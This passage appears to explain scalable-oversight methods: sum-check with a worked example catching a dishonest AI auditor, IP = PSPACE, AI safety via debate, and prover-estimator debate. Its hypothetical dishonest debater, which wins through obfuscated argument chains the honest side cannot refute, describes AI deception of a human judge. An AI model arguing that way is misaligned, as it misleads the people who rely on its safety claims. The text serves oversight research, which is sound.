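A user can sometimes check an AI auditor's claim that a program is safe by asking the auditor random questions. One way to do this is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990. The prover, here the auditor, claims that a program has a certain number of triggers, and the verifier, here the user, tests that claim.

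Take a login program that lets anyone in if "x1 and not x2" is true, where x1 and x2 are option flags. Its only trigger is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, but a dishonest prover claims that it has none. The verifier first turns the condition into arithmetic by replacing "not x2" with 1 − x2 and "and" with multiplication:

g(x1, x2) = x1(1 − x2)

This equals 1 for the trigger and 0 for the other three settings of the flags, so the sum of all four values is the number of triggers. The verifier could easily compute this sum here, but not with 64 flags. The protocol avoids computing the whole sum directly by also using values of x1 and x2 other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, as in the earlier example of correcting a program's answers.

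1. The verifier asks for the sum of g(x1, 0) and g(x1, 1), written as a formula in x1. The correct formula is x1(1 − 0) + x1(1 − 1), which simplifies to x1. Its values at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 add up to 1, which would reveal the trigger. The prover therefore has to send a false formula whose values add up to 0. Suppose it sends the constant 0.
2. The verifier confirms that the values add up to 0, then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x1, say 40. The prover's formula gives 0 there, but the correct one gives 40. To keep up the lie, the prover now has to defend the false claim that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 0.
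3. The verifier asks for g(40, x2) as a formula in x2. The correct formula is 40(1 − x2), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 40. The prover again needs values that add up to 0, and again sends the constant 0.
4. The verifier picks a random number for x2, say 7, and calculates g(40, 7) directly. The result is 40 × (1 − 7) = −240, which is 63 modulo 101. The prover's formula gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

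The verifier accepts only linear formulas, because g is linear in each flag. Two different linear formulas agree on at most one of the 101 possible numbers. The prover in this example avoids detection only if the verifier picks 0 for x1 or 1 for x2. A different false formula could change these numbers, but there would still be at most one per round. Over two rounds, the prover's chance of avoiding detection is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%. If a program has no trigger, an honest prover can answer every question correctly and always passes.

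For larger programs, the verifier needs a larger modulus, because modulo 101 a program with exactly 101 triggers would appear to have none. With 64 flags, the verifier can use a prime above 2^64. If each flag appears at most ten times in the condition, the prover's formulas have degree at most 10, and two different formulas agree at no more than ten points. Over 64 rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 640/2^64, less than one in 10^16. The verifier checks one short formula per round and evaluates the condition once at the end.

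This doesn't give every safe program a short proof of the kind discussed earlier. The protocol works because the prover has to send each formula before it knows the next random number. A record of the conversation wouldn't convince anyone else, because they couldn't rule out that the prover knew the numbers in advance.

### The cost of being an honest prover

IP (interactive proof) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every true "yes" answer in this way, while false claims have only a small probability of being accepted. In 1990, Adi Shamir used the ideas behind sum-check to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes the question of whether a Boolean program with loops can ever reach a bad state, so in principle a user with an ordinary computer could confirm that no sequence of requests, however long, sets off a backdoor in such a program.

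However, the theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power. In the example with 64 flags, the obvious way to compute the first formula is to add up g over all 2^63 settings of the other flags. At a billion settings per second, that would take about 292 years for each value of x1 the prover needs. A shortcut that worked for every condition would let the prover count triggers efficiently, and therefore solve SAT.

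The protocol can be infeasible even for a prover that knows why a program is safe. The verifier asks about numbers that aren't real flag settings, such as 40 and 7, and a proof that no flag setting is a trigger may not help the prover calculate the answers. An auditor with a short proof should send it instead of running the protocol.

Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, its members hoped that theorems like IP = PSPACE could help a weak but trustworthy verifier get the truth from a powerful AI. He points out that this requires stating the claim mathematically, which nobody knows how to do for a claim such as "this AI will be nice". With code, such a protocol can establish only what the specification covers.

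### Debate between two AI systems

A user can also make two AI systems argue against each other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having the systems take turns making statements and a human judge then decide which was more truthful and useful. They treated the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and compared different ways of using the judge to complexity classes. A judge who answers questions alone can handle problems in P, and one who checks a single piece of evidence can handle problems in NP. They proved that a judge who watches a debate with polynomially many moves can handle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

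Suppose the debaters disagree about whether changing one line would make a program safe. The supporter names a change, the opponent names an input meant to trigger a backdoor in the changed program, and the judge runs the changed program on that input. If a change that works exists, the supporter can win by naming it, because no input will then trigger a backdoor. Otherwise, the opponent can always win by finding a trigger for whatever change the supporter names. The judge runs only one program once, even though the claim concerns every possible one-line change and every input.

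Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur Go player who can estimate which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play, even though the amateur can't play at their level.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption. If one debater claims that a program has no trigger, the other can win by naming one, and a perfect debater would always find one if it existed. But a real debater can't forge the signature that the xz backdoor requires or reverse a cryptographic hash. If the judge sides with whoever claims safety when nobody names a trigger, the debate is no more reliable than the opponent's ability to find one.

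### Arguments that nobody can refute

In some forms of debate, a dishonest debater can also win by making a long chain of argument to which its opponent has no short, simple reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with identifying this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020.

For example, suppose a program with the stored-hash backdoor has one 128-bit trigger, and the honest debater has good reason to believe it exists but doesn't know what it is. The dishonest debater splits its claim of safety into two parts: no trigger starts with 0, and no trigger starts with 1. One part must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which and has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen part in the same way, and so on for all 128 bits.

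The honest debater can reach the trigger only by guessing correctly 128 times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 2^128. The debate will almost certainly end with a harmless input, and the honest debater will appear to have been wrong. The judge could reject any argument too long to check completely, but that would also exclude correct long arguments.

### Debates that an honest side can afford

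The 2018 debate proposal assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always win by simulating only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent simulates exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that make random choices.

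Debate can let a judge settle a dispute about a long computation by checking a single step. Suppose two debaters disagree about what a program outputs after a million steps on a particular input. Each states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If they agree about that, their disagreement must concern the second half; otherwise it concerns the first. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check. The honest debater only has to run the program once and keep a record. A judge with a computer could rerun an ordinary program, so debate is more useful when each step needs a person's judgement.

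Debates like this settle what a program does on an input someone has already supplied. Finding an input that triggers a backdoor can still take exponential work, and a polynomial limit on the honest side's effort doesn't help if that search is infeasible.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

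In the stored-hash example, the estimator could give each of the two parts a 50% chance of being true instead of having to guess which one is false. If the prover knows no more about the trigger than the estimator does, the prover has no reliable way to show that either probability should be higher or lower.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities. Arguments about safety could fail this requirement. Suppose an honest prover divides a program into 1,000 parts and argues that each is safe. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the whole program has only a 37% chance. If each has a 99.99% chance, the whole program has a 90% chance. The estimator and the prover might never settle such a small difference, so the judge might not accept a correct argument.

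Stability affects only whether the method is useful. Without it, a user might not get confirmation that a safe program is safe, but the protocol's guarantee against false arguments would still hold as long as the estimator is honest and capable enough to defeat them.

Experiments on debate have mostly tested much easier situations. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges who couldn't see a short story answered questions about it more accurately after the debating models had trained against each other. A 2023 experiment on the same kind of question also found that debate helped, whereas a 2022 experiment had found no benefit. The 2023 researchers attributed the difference to longer debates, a larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, and letting the judge ask questions. In all these experiments, an honest debater could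 look up the evidence in the story, but one arguing about a well-hidden backdoor may have no trigger to show.
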